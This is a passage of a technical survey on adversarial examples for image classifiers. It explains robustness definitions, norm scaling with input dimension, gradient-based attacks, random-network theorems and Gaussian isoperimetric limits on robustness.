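# Adversarial examples in high dimensions: what robustness costs as inputs grow, and what changes when inputs are Gaussian

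## What an adversarial example is and what robustness can cost

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning classifier give a different answer. In the usual illustration, a network correctly labels a picture of a panda, but gives it a different label after an attacker slightly changes the pixels. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) notes that the two pictures can look identical to a person.

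Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found adversarial examples in deep networks and named them in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They started with pictures that AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, labelled correctly. They then chose a wrong label and used a numerical optimiser to find a very small change that would produce it. AlexNet labelled every altered picture in the paper's printed sample an ostrich. The average distortion over 64 pictures was about 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

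Random changes do far less harm than adversarial ones. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in 28 by 28 grey pixels, one small network misclassified every image altered by the optimiser, at an average distortion of 0.065. Random noise of size 0.3, more than four times as large, made the same network misclassify only 4.3% of the images. So adversarial examples are rare among the inputs near a given image, and an attacker has to search for them. The altered images also caused errors in a second network, which misclassified 20.3% of them but none of the originals.

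Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, trace the idea of evading a classifier to earlier work on spam filters, and credit Biggio and colleagues with independently discovering the same phenomenon. A year after the AlexNet experiments, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that a single gradient calculation is enough to produce an adversarial example. They changed the label that GoogLeNet, another deep image network, gave to a photograph without moving any coordinate by more than 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. They attributed this to the nearly linear behaviour of networks, which lets many tiny changes add up. Defences have improved since, but Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, still describe provable robustness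 for large modern systems as far out of reach.

### The basic quantities

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one of a fixed set of labels. The input is a list of d real numbers, called its coordinates, and d is the input dimension. A 32 by 32 colour image has 1,024 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072. The adversary adds a perturbation z, also a list of d numbers, and the classifier receives x + z. Without a limit on the size of z, the problem would be meaningless, because the adversary could replace an image of a panda with an image of a bus. This limit is called the perturbation radius r, and the points x + z within it form the perturbation ball around x.

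Most papers measure the size of a perturbation z by its ℓ2 norm or its ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of z, the square root of z₁² + … + z_d². The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any coordinate. An ℓ∞ limit of r lets the adversary change every coordinate at once, each by up to r. Under an ℓ2 limit of r, the squared changes can sum to at most r², so the adversary can change one coordinate by r or many coordinates by smaller amounts.

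Now let x be a random input with true label y. Three probabilities describe how well f does:

- standard error: the probability that f(x) ≠ y
- robust risk: the probability that f(x + z) ≠ y for some z of norm at most r
- boundary volume: the probability that f(x + z) ≠ f(x) for some z of norm at most r

The boundary volume is named after the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier switches from one label to another. It doesn't depend on the true labels, so a classifier that gives every input the same label has boundary volume zero even if it is useless.

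Robust risk is at most standard error plus boundary volume, as Lange and colleagues note. Suppose some allowed z gives f(x + z) ≠ y. If f(x) ≠ y, then x counts toward the standard error. If f(x) = y, then f(x + z) ≠ f(x), so x counts toward the boundary volume. The sum can exceed the robust risk because inputs that are both misclassified and close to the boundary are counted twice. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, get an exact equality by including only correctly classified inputs in the boundary term.

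The boundary volume is also a lower bound on the robust risk, because if f(x) and f(x + z) differ, they can't both equal y. A classifier with standard error 5% and boundary volume 10% therefore has robust risk between 10% and 15%. This is why much of the theory works with the boundary volume alone and adds the standard error at the end.

### A changed answer and a wrong answer

Zhang and colleagues give a small example in which the most accurate classifier is the least robust. The inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true label alternates between stripes of width r. A classifier that labels every input correctly has standard error 0, but its robust risk is 1 because every input lies within r of a stripe with the opposite label. A classifier that always returns the same label has standard error 1/2. Its robust risk is also 1/2, which is lower than that of the accurate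 classifier.

The first classifier is never wrong. When the adversary pushes a point into the next stripe, the true label changes too, and the new output is correct. The robust risk still counts this as a failure because it compares the new output with the old label. Gourdeau and colleagues point out that even the true labelling function can have positive robust risk for this reason. Their extreme example is parity, where the label depends on whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even. Flipping any one of those bits changes the label, so at a radius of one bit the correct function has robust risk 1.

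Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort definitions of an adversarial example by what each compares the new output f(x + z) with. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, show how much this choice matters. They changed 20 pixels of a handwritten 3 so that a person reads it as a 5, but an overly rigid classifier still returned 3.

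| The definition compares f(x + z) with | Classifier still returns 3 | Classifier returns 5 |
|---|---|---|
| the old output, f(x) | no failure | failure |
| the true label of x | no failure | failure |
| the true label of x + z | failure | no failure |

The definition in the third row is closest to what most people would want, but it is the hardest to use because someone has to know the true label of inputs that never occurred in the data. Diochnos and colleagues show that all three definitions agree when the classifier is right at x and the true label stays the same throughout the perturbation ball. A constant true label is a fair assumption for imperceptible changes to photographs, but it can fail badly for larger r. Tramèr and colleagues examined a digit classifier that was mathematically guaranteed, on 87% of test images, to keep the correct label under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. The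 guarantee was valid, but it also covered images whose true label had changed. When they altered digits by hand within the same limit, the classifier agreed with human readers on only 12% of them.

### What counts as small

A perturbation radius is meaningful only when the norm is specified. If every coordinate of a perturbation z has absolute value r, its ℓ∞ norm is r, but its ℓ2 norm is r√d because the squares sum to d·r². In general, the ℓ2 norm of a perturbation is at least its ℓ∞ norm and at most √d times as large. The two norms are equal when only one coordinate changes, and they differ by the full factor of √d when all coordinates change by the same absolute value.

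The factor is large in ordinary experimental settings. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) reports experiments with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 colour photographs. MNIST images have 784 coordinates, so a radius of 0.3 allows changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 0.3 × √784 = 8.4. The CIFAR-10 radius allows lengths up to about 1.7. In a 224 by 224 colour picture, with 150,528 coordinates, even a barely recordable ℓ∞ change of 0.007 can have an ℓ2 length of 2.7.

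An image whose pixel values are all near 1/2 has ℓ2 length near √d/2, which is about 28 for CIFAR-10, so the largest allowed change, 1.7, is about 6% of the image's length. For a fixed ℓ∞ radius, that percentage stays the same as d grows, because the ℓ2 lengths of the perturbation and the image both grow like √d. A fixed ℓ2 radius becomes a smaller fraction of the input's length as d grows. Some theorems rescale inputs to length 1, where a radius of r corresponds to r√d for inputs of length √d, so two results can look contradictory when they differ only in this convention.

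Neither norm measures how much a change alters what an image shows. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a change of ℓ2 length 19. For comparison, they showed a random change of the same length, which only adds noise.

### Gaussian inputs

Much of the theory replaces images with standard Gaussian inputs, whose d coordinates are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Its arguments rely mainly on two facts about these inputs.

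When d is large, nearly all standard Gaussian inputs lie in a thin shell far from the origin, at a distance close to √d. The squared length of an input is a sum of d independent terms, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so it has mean d and variance 2d. It therefore typically deviates from d by order √d, which means that the length itself typically deviates from √d by an amount that does not grow with d. *Concentration of the squared norm of a high dimensional sub-gaussian vector* (Spokoiny, 2023) gives explicit bounds for general Gaussian vectors. In the standard case, for any t > 0, the squared length exceeds d + 2√(td) + 2t with probability at most e^(−t), and falls below d − 2√(td) with probability at most e^(−t). For d = 3,072 and t = 7, this puts the length between 52.7 and 58.2 with probability at least 99.8%.

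Along any fixed direction, though, the distribution of the same inputs does not depend on d. If u is a direction of length 1, the projection of x on u is u₁x₁ + … + u_d x_d. This is a sum of independent normal variables with mean 0, whose variances add up to u₁² + … + u_d² = 1, so the projection is a standard normal variable for every d.

Together, the two facts make "robust" ambiguous even for the simplest classifier, which splits the space by a hyperplane through the origin. The ℓ2 distance from an input to the hyperplane is the absolute value of one such projection. In every dimension, the boundary volume at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1 is about 8%, and half of all inputs lie within 0.67 of the hyperplane. As d grows, the classifier stays equally robust in absolute terms but becomes much less robust relative to the length of the input. A distance of 0.67 is about 1.2% of the typical length at d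 = 3,072 and under 0.2% at d = 150,528.

Theorists like these Gaussian inputs because the distribution looks the same from every direction, so they can rotate the problem to make the direction they care about the first coordinate. Many probabilities, including the 8% above, then have exact formulas. Assuming Gaussian inputs doesn't restrict how they are labeled, so it doesn't by itself make classification easy.

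The Gaussian model leaves out most of the structure of a photograph, including the strong correlation between neighbouring pixels and the upper and lower limits on their values. Its coordinates are independent and unbounded, and a sample shown on a screen looks like static. Diochnos and colleagues, who study random strings of bits, say that their own impossibility results and others like them don't cover the distributions behind images or voices, and they offer such results as first steps.

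### Five costs

Robustness can be expensive in several currencies, and each raises its own question about d:

- Radius: how large a perturbation can a classifier withstand, and does that radius shrink as d grows?
- Accuracy: how much standard error must a classifier accept in exchange for a low robust risk?
- Data: how many more labelled examples does a learner need to be robust as well as accurate?
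- Model size: how many more parameters does a robust classifier need?
- Computing time: how long does it take to find a robust classifier when one exists?

A quantity is dimension-independent if it does not grow with d (or, for a radius, does not shrink). A result can be dimension-independent in one quantity and not in another, so the term should be applied to a specific quantity. For example, the algorithm of Lange and colleagues for standard Gaussian inputs produces a classifier whose standard error is within ε of the best among all classifiers with boundary volume at most Kr at every ℓ2 radius r. The boundary volume of the classifier it produces is at most a constant times Kr, and this bound does not depend on d. The algorithm's running time is a power of d. When Kr is no larger than about ε, the exponent grows roughly as K²/ε², and that ratio is already 100 for K = 1 and ε = 0.1. For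 fixed K and ε, the exponent is dimension-independent, but the running time grows with d and may be impractical.

The number of examples needed for robust learning depends just as much on the setting. Gourdeau and colleagues studied a very simple kind of rule, which labels a string of d random bits 1 exactly when certain chosen bits are all 1. They count a failure when the learned classifier disagrees with the true label of the perturbed string. If the adversary can flip at most a fixed multiple of log d bits, a number of examples polynomial in d is enough to learn the rule robustly. If the number of flips grows faster than log d, no algorithm can do this with polynomially many examples, however long it runs. Lange and colleagues point out that the broad class they learn from Gaussian inputs can require exponentially many examples when nothing is assumed about the inputs.

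## How many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues began their explanation of adversarial examples with a linear classifier. It multiplies each coordinate of the input by a weight and adds the products to get a score, w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. The label depends on whether the score is positive or negative.

A perturbation z changes the score by w·z. Under an ℓ∞ limit of r, the adversary does the most damage by moving every coordinate by r, in a direction that depends on the sign of its weight. All d small effects then push the score the same way and add up to r(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) = r‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the ℓ1 norm of w.

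If each of the d coordinates can change by at most r, and the weights have average absolute value a, the score of a linear classifier can change by at most r·a·d. Adding coordinates therefore increases the possible effect on the score, even though each coordinate's change stays just as small. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a sensible classifier would ignore changes too small for an 8-bit image to record, but a linear one can't, because it responds only to their weighted sum.

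They tested this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Moving each pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the error rate to 99%, although people can still read digits altered this much. For a network, they used the gradient in place of the weights. The gradient lists how fast the training loss changes as each input coordinate changes. The fast gradient sign method, the one-step attack that fooled GoogLeNet, moves every coordinate by r in the direction given by the sign of its gradient entry. With r = 0.25, it made a small network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST test digits.

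### A worked example

If a list of d weights w has ℓ2 length 1 and every weight has the same absolute value, each weight is 1/√d or −1/√d, so ‖w‖₁ = d × 1/√d = √d. For standard Gaussian inputs, the score follows a standard normal distribution for every d, so we can judge how far a perturbation moves it on the same scale as d grows.

| Perturbation | Change in score, d = 3,072 | Change in score, d = 150,528 |
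|---|---|---|
| Every coordinate moves by 0.03, worst signs | 1.7 | 11.6 |
| Every coordinate moves by 0.03, random signs | about 0.03 | about 0.03 |
| Worst change of ℓ2 length 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

If the sign of each change is chosen to push the score as far as possible towards the other label, the score moves by 0.03√d. At d = 3,072, this flips the label of every input whose score is within 1.7 of zero, which is about 90% of inputs. At d = 150,528, the size of a 224 by 224 colour picture, fewer than one input in 10³⁰ would keep its label.

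With random signs, most of the effects cancel. The change in score is a sum of d terms, each 0.03/√d or −0.03/√d with equal probability. Their variances add up to 0.03², so the typical change is 0.03 whatever the dimension. Both perturbations move every coordinate by 0.03, so they have the same ℓ2 length, 0.03√d, and differ only in their signs.

An ℓ2 limit of r on z removes the growth. The score can change by at most the length of w times the length of z, which is at most r when w has length 1. With r = 0.03, the score changes by at most 0.03, whether the input has ten coordinates or 150,528.

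When w has length 1, ‖w‖₁ ranges from 1, for a classifier that uses a single coordinate, to √d, for one that uses all of them equally. A classifier that relies on a few coordinates avoids most of this growth with d. Independent Gaussian weights still give a ‖w‖₁ of about 0.8√d.

### Random and worst-case perturbations

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) found in *Robustness of classifiers* that, for linear classifiers, a random perturbation must be about √d times as long as the shortest one that changes the label. The shortest perturbation goes straight to the hyperplane, along the weight vector w. A random unit vector has a component of only about 1/√d along w, so a perturbation in that direction has to be about √d times as long to reach the hyperplane. At d = 150,528, the factor is about 388.

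Researchers have also studied an adversary who can only combine m randomly chosen directions. The part of w that lies within those directions is about √(m/d) times as long as w, so the shortest successful perturbation is about √(d/m) times as long as without the restriction. If m is 1% of d, that factor is 10. Ten times an imperceptible change may still be imperceptible, so an adversary can do harm with access to only a small random part of the input space.

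The decision boundary of a network is curved, but Fawzi and colleagues prove that the same ratio holds up to constant factors if the boundary is flat enough for a large ball to fit on each side at every boundary point. For large m, the ball's radius must be at least about 5d/m times the distance from the input to the boundary, or 500 times that distance when m is 1% of d. This condition is hard to check directly in high dimensions, so they tested the predicted ratio on four trained image classifiers, with 1,000 images each. For values of m between d/4 and d/100, the average ratio was within 10% of √(d/m). In another test, they limited the perturbation to combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at different positions and sizes, and changed a network's answer with text too faint to see.

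Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) show in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* that tests with random noise can easily miss this weakness. They trained networks to distinguish pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. In the median case, test accuracy was 95.8%, and a gradient-based attack succeeded on 90% of test images. They then applied 2,000 random perturbations to each of these vulnerable images. With perturbations up to twice as long as the attack, the label changed at least once for only 0.2% of the images. This rose to 2.6% with perturbations up to five times as long, and 41% with perturbations up to ten times as long. ResNet50, a larger network that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, was vulnerable to the attack on 94% of images, but noise up to ten times as long changed the label for only 2.5% of those.

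The 41% is much more than a flat boundary would produce. At d = 3,072, a random perturbation ten times as long as the distance to a hyperplane crosses it less than once in ten million draws. The networks' boundaries may have been curved. The attack may also have overestimated the distance to the boundary, because it searched in only one direction.

Sutton and colleagues prove that the chance of random noise pushing an input across a flat boundary is exponentially small in the dimension d when the noise is at most a fixed multiple of the input's distance to the boundary. This result requires a gap between the data and the boundary. They also construct a case where the typical distance to the boundary shrinks to zero as d grows, and random noise still causes errors in any dimension.

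Training on noisy images is a weak defence for the same reason. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with random changes of 0.25 to each pixel, and it misclassified 86.2% of the digits altered by their one-step attack. A network trained on adversarial examples misclassified 17.9%. Sutton and colleagues later found that even large random noise during training barely reduced vulnerability on CIFAR-10 and lowered accuracy a lot.

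### Gradients that grow with the image

The estimate r·a·d assumes that the average weight a stays fixed as d grows. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, point out that in practice the weights get smaller as d grows. Before training, engineers set the weights at random, with a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs a neuron receives, to keep the signal from growing or dying out as it passes through the layers. A neuron that reads d coordinates therefore starts with weights of size about 1/√d, and their ℓ1 norm is about d × 1/√d = √d. The worst change to the output then grows like r√d, which is slower than r·d.

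The calculation extends to deep networks made of ReLU neurons, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The derivative of the output with respect to one input coordinate is a sum over all paths from that coordinate to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights if all its neurons are active, and zero otherwise. A wider network has more paths but starts with smaller weights, and these two effects cancel in the gradient's average squared ℓ2 norm, so the ℓ2 norm doesn't depend on d or the network's layout. If the network treats all input coordinates alike, each entry of the gradient has size about 1/√d, and the ℓ1 norm grows like √d.

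This result covers fully connected networks, in which every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer, and convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the image. It relies on the approximation that each ReLU switches off half its inputs independently of the weights. It does not cover residual connections, the shortcuts between layers that many networks use.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested whether the growth persists after training. They enlarged the 32 by 32 pictures of CIFAR-10 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, then trained networks with the same number of parameters at each size. From the smallest size to the largest, d grows by a factor of 64 and √d by a factor of 8. Accuracy on images that had not been attacked was the same at all four sizes. The ℓ1 norm of the gradient grew in proportion to √d, and attacks with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.08%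 of the pixel range succeeded more often on the larger pictures.

Copying pixels adds no information to a picture and doesn't have to make a classifier more vulnerable. A classifier could average the copies of each pixel and pass the result to a network trained on the original small pictures. If the adversary changes each copy by at most r, their average also changes by at most r, so this classifier is just as robust in the ℓ∞ norm as the small network. Ordinary training didn't lead to this solution. Since the enlarged pictures were no harder to classify robustly, the growth in vulnerability in this experiment came from the networks and how they were trained.

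Adversarial training, which teaches the network to label training images correctly after an attack has altered them, did much better. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes several small gradient steps while staying within the allowed radius. As they increased the radius used in training, the growth with √d weakened and eventually disappeared. Accuracy began to fall only when the growth had almost gone. The adversarially trained networks reached about the same combinations of accuracy and robustness at every image size, as if they had first shrunk the pictures back to 32 by 32.

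A second experiment used photographs from 12 broad ImageNet classes that really had 256 by 256 pixels. Adversarial training gave better combinations of accuracy and robustness at full resolution than on shrunken copies, so the extra detail was useful. But the robustness did not carry over fully to new images. During training, the gradients shrank on the training images and grew on the test images, and the gap between them grew roughly as √d.

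### Networks with random weights

A steep gradient doesn't guarantee a nearby adversarial example, because the output could level off before it changes sign. Several theorems rule this out for networks with random Gaussian weights, which is roughly the state of a network before training. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) started this line of work. It proved that for a fixed input x of ℓ2 length ‖x‖ and most choices of the weights, some change of length about ‖x‖/√d flips the sign of the output, ignoring logarithmic factors. That is about 1.8% of the input's length at d = 3,072 and 0.26% at d = 150,528. The proof requires each layer to be much narrower than the one before.

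Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, give a proof that shows why this happens. Their network has k neurons with random weights. It adds up their outputs with random plus and minus signs and divides by √k, and the sign of the result f(x) is the label. For an input of ℓ2 length √d, the proof establishes three facts that hold with high probability:

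1. The output f(x) has constant size, meaning that it doesn't grow with d or k. The random signs make most of the k terms cancel.
2. The gradient of f at x has constant ℓ2 length, and in particular it isn't close to zero.
3. The gradient changes very little near x. If the neurons respond smoothly to their inputs, moving x by a constant distance changes the gradient by only about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors.

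Suppose f(x) = 1 and the gradient has length 1. If f were linear, a step of length 2 against the gradient would lower the output to −1. Because the gradient changes slightly along the way, the true output differs from −1 by an amount of order 1/√d, which is too small to make the output positive again when d is large. For large d, the step is also short compared with the input, which has length √d.

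This theorem allows many more neurons than input coordinates, as long as the number of neurons isn't exponential in d. Bubeck and colleagues also prove a version for ReLU neurons, whose gradient can jump. They note that in this version a single direction, computed from the weights alone, would work for different inputs.

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the result to any fixed number of layers, with a bound on the change that grows with depth. It also shows that a random ReLU network can become almost constant if the number of layers grows as a suitable power of d. Such a network gives nearly every input the same answer, so it has no adversarial examples but is useless as a classifier.

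*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the restrictions on width, according to *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*. The convolutional paper proves that, with probability at least 95%, one gradient step changes the output of a random convolutional network. The step has length of order ‖x‖/√d when most input values are not close to zero. The hardest part is bounding how much a random convolution can stretch its input. The proof uses a Fourier decomposition to split the input space into small parts, each of which the convolution handles separately. It requires a fixed number of layers, layer widths that don't increase much from one layer to the next, and smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU.

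Much smaller changes would not be enough to change the classification in general. Even for a random linear classifier, the distance from a given input to the boundary is usually of order ‖x‖/√d. A random network of moderate depth is therefore about as fragile near a typical input as a random hyperplane.

### Attacks on part of the input

An adversary may control only some of the input, such as one of several sensors. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) tested how much this limits an attack. For each image, they confined the perturbation to m randomly chosen coordinates or to a random m-dimensional subspace.

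In the linear model, an adversary who controls m random coordinates can exploit only the weights on those coordinates, which on average make up a fraction m/d of ‖w‖₁. An ℓ∞ attack therefore needs a radius d/m times as large to have the same effect as an attack on all d coordinates. An ℓ2 attack needs a radius √(d/m) times as large, the same factor that Fawzi and colleagues found. With control of 10% of the coordinates, the adversary needs about 10 times the ℓ∞ radius or 3.2 times the ℓ2 radius.

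Godfrey and colleagues ran PGD attacks on trained networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and plotted the success rate against r for different values of m. The curves looked very different, but rescaling r by the predicted factors made them almost coincide. The success rate dropped substantially only when the adversary controlled less than about 10% of the dimensions. The prediction was less accurate when the limit was on the perturbation's ℓ1 norm. The experiments used random subspaces, and an adversary who can choose the subspace may do better.

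These results favour an explanation based on local linearity. Godfrey and colleagues also compared their curves with a formula from a theorem about every classifier on certain kinds of data, but the formula didn't clearly fit. They don't count this as a refutation, because the theorem gives only a bound and was meant to show that adversarial examples are common.

### After training

Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether training preserves the nearly linear behaviour of networks with random weights. Experiments on trained networks suggest that much of it remains, at least for small perturbations. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with several defences and attacked them with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.5% of the pixel range. The average size of a network's gradient predicted its vulnerability almost perfectly, whichever defence was used. Directly penalising large gradients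 during training worked about as well as adversarial training.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) concludes that its experiments falsify the basic assumption of the linear explanation. A ReLU network divides its input space into many regions and is exactly linear within each one. The paper found that the straight line from an image to its adversarial version crosses many of these regions. Lines in the direction of the fast gradient sign attack also tended to cross more regions than lines in random directions.

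That evidence rules out a network that is exactly linear between the two images, but the explanation can still work if the network is only approximately linear. A line can cross many regions while the gradient changes only slightly at each border, so counting regions doesn't measure how much the gradient changes in total. The proof by Bartlett and colleagues allows sudden changes in the gradient as long as the total change is small compared with the gradient itself.

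Larger perturbations are harder to explain this way. Bubeck and colleagues note that networks trained against one-step attacks often remain vulnerable to multi-step attacks, and they describe this as a theoretical challenge. If the network were linear throughout the perturbation ball, one step would find the worst perturbation and more steps would not help.

A classifier is vulnerable when its gradient is large compared with its score, and training can change both. Linearity alone doesn't make it fragile. A linear score with small weights changes very little under attack, and Bartlett and colleagues cite a training method that makes networks more robust while keeping them locally linear.

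### Scaling the radius with the dimension

Whether the problem gets worse with d depends on how r changes with d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues keep the ℓ∞ radius fixed and let the ℓ2 radius grow like √d, as the image's length does. The worst change to the output of an untrained network then grows like √d in both norms. If the ℓ2 radius stays fixed instead, the worst ℓ2 change doesn't grow with d, because the gradient's ℓ2 norm doesn't depend on d. In the random-weight theorems too, the boundary stays at a roughly constant ℓ2 distance while the input gets longer.

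For photographs at increasing resolution, a fixed ℓ∞ radius seems the fairer comparison, since it allows the same change in brightness at each pixel. Under a fixed ℓ2 radius, an adversary who alters the whole picture must make fainter changes as the number of pixels grows. With a fixed ℓ∞ radius, the √d growth occurs in networks at the start of training, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found it after ordinary training.

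The difference between the classes can also grow with dimension, so vulnerability to tiny changes still isn't inevitable. In the worked example, the score had standard deviation 1 whatever the dimension, because the coordinates were independent and their contributions mostly cancelled. Suppose that the centres of two classes differ by c in every coordinate, with signs that match the weights. Their scores then differ by c√d. An ℓ∞ attack of size r moves a score by at most r√d, so it can push an input from the centre of one class to the midpoint only if r is at least c/2, however large d is.

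Photographs may behave more like this second case than like independent Gaussian coordinates, because neighbouring pixels become more correlated as resolution increases. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argue that higher resolution should therefore make images easier to classify, and look for the cause of the vulnerability in the networks. In theorems that apply to every classifier, the vulnerability comes from the distribution of the inputs instead.

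## When every imperfect classifier is vulnerable

A classifier's error set contains every input whose predicted label differs from that input's own true label. If we expand this set to include every point within distance r of it, the expanded set's probability is the chance that a random input has an error within distance r. An isoperimetric inequality gives a lower bound on how fast this probability grows with r. The bound holds for every set of a given probability, so it limits the robustness of every classifier with a given error rate, whatever its architecture or training.

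### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

Of all regions in the plane with a given area, the disc has the shortest boundary. For standard Gaussian inputs, halfspaces take the place of discs. If a set has probability p, then enlarging it by an ℓ2 distance r gives a set with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r),

with equality for halfspaces. Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33, because a standard normal variable falls below −2.33 with probability 1%. According to Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, Sudakov and Tsirelson first proved the inequality in 1974.

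Proving that no other set grows more slowly is hard, but the halfspace case is easy to check. For a unit vector u, the halfspace of all inputs whose projection on u is at most a has probability Φ(a), because the projection is a standard normal variable. Enlarging the halfspace by r moves its boundary outward by r, which raises the probability to Φ(a + r) in any dimension d.

Suppose a classifier misclassifies 1% of inputs. The probability that an input lies within distance r of an error is then at least Φ(−2.33 + r). At r = 2.33 this bound is Φ(0) = 1/2, so at least half of all inputs lie within 2.33 of an error, in any dimension. At least 99% lie within 4.65.

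| Standard error | Half of all inputs have an error within | Share of typical length, d = 3,072 | Share of typical length, d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 2.3% | 0.33% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 4.2% | 0.60% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 5.6% | 0.80% |
| one in a million | 4.75 | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| one in a billion | 6.00 | 10.8% | 1.5% |

The distance grows slowly as accuracy improves. Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a billion makes errors ten million times rarer but increases the distance only by a factor of 2.6.

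These distances are for the most favourable error set, a halfspace. Suppose instead that the classifier is wrong on the shortest 1% of inputs, which form a ball around the origin. When d is large, input length has a standard deviation of only about 0.71, so half of all inputs lie within about 1.64 of that ball.

Relative to the length of the input, the distances in the table shrink as d grows, just as they did for a hyperplane through the origin. For half of all inputs to be further from the nearest error than 10% of the typical input length, a classifier's error rate must be below about 1.5 in 100 million at d = 3,072. At d = 150,528 it must be below 10⁻³⁰⁰, which is too low for any test to confirm.

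The inequality does not imply that the absolute ℓ2 radius shrinks as d grows. If a classifier's error set is a halfspace, half of all inputs are at least 2.33 from an error, whatever the value of d. A change of 2.33 spread evenly over 3,072 coordinates moves each by only 0.042 standard deviations, but the same change made perpendicular to the halfspace's boundary moves an input from the middle of the distribution to the outermost 1%.

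The same inequality limits how often a classifier's answer can stay fixed, whether or not the answer is right. If a classifier splits the inputs evenly between two labels, each region has probability 1/2, and expanding it by a distance r raises its probability to at least Φ(r). So at least Φ(r) − 1/2 of the probability lies within r outside each region, and the boundary volume is at least 2Φ(r) − 1, or 8% at r = 0.1. A hyperplane through the origin attains this bound exactly, so no evenly split classifier has a smaller boundary volume, even if it makes no errors.

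Many classifiers have a far larger boundary volume. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, describe one that labels unit cubes alternately, like a checkerboard. For changes of ℓ2 length r, its boundary volume is at least 1 − (1 − r)^d. At d = 3,072, a change of length 0.001 can alter the label of at least 95% of inputs, compared with 0.08% for the hyperplane. The best possible radius does not depend on dimension, but a classifier with a badly shaped boundary can still lose robustness as d grows.

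### Two concentric spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) tests this kind of argument on a problem simple enough to analyse completely. Half of the inputs lie on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre, and the classifier has to tell which sphere an input came from. A classifier can do this perfectly by measuring the length of the input.

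With d = 500, a ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million random points, made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. A gradient attack that put the point back on its own sphere after every step, so the true label never changed, still found errors. They were at an average ℓ2 distance of 0.18 from random starting points on the inner sphere, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. In dimensions below 100 the attack found no errors, although that doesn't prove there were none.

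On a sphere of radius 1, each coordinate is roughly normal with standard deviation 1/√d, so an isoperimetric inequality for the sphere gives nearly the Gaussian distances divided by √d. Gilmer and colleagues prove that the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error is at most of order Φ⁻¹(accuracy)/√d, however the errors are arranged. At d = 500, their approximation to the best possible distance is 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for a rate of one in 10 million. The network made too few errors for its error rate to be measured, but a distance of 0.18 is not surprisingly small for a classifier that accurate.

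They also trained 60 networks with three architectures and different amounts of data, and compared the error rates with the distances that the attack found. All three architectures, including one with eight layers and 29 million parameters, came close to the theoretical limit. On this task, then, the networks had no peculiar defect that put their errors unusually near, and a network had to make fewer errors to move them further away.

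One of the three architectures suits the problem well because it squares its inputs. It rotates the input, multiplies each squared coordinate by a learned coefficient, adds the results and compares the sum with 1. It makes no errors exactly when all 500 coefficients lie between 0.59 and 1. With unlimited training data, it learned such coefficients and had no adversarial examples.

With a million training examples, the same network again made no mistakes on 20 million new points, but more than half of its coefficients were outside the range. For a random point, the errors from these coefficients average out, but an attacker can move the point towards the coordinates where they don't. When Gilmer and colleagues started the network at a perfect solution and continued ordinary training, they found adversarial examples after 1,000 steps, because the training objective was the average loss, not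 the worst case.

### From Gaussian inputs to images

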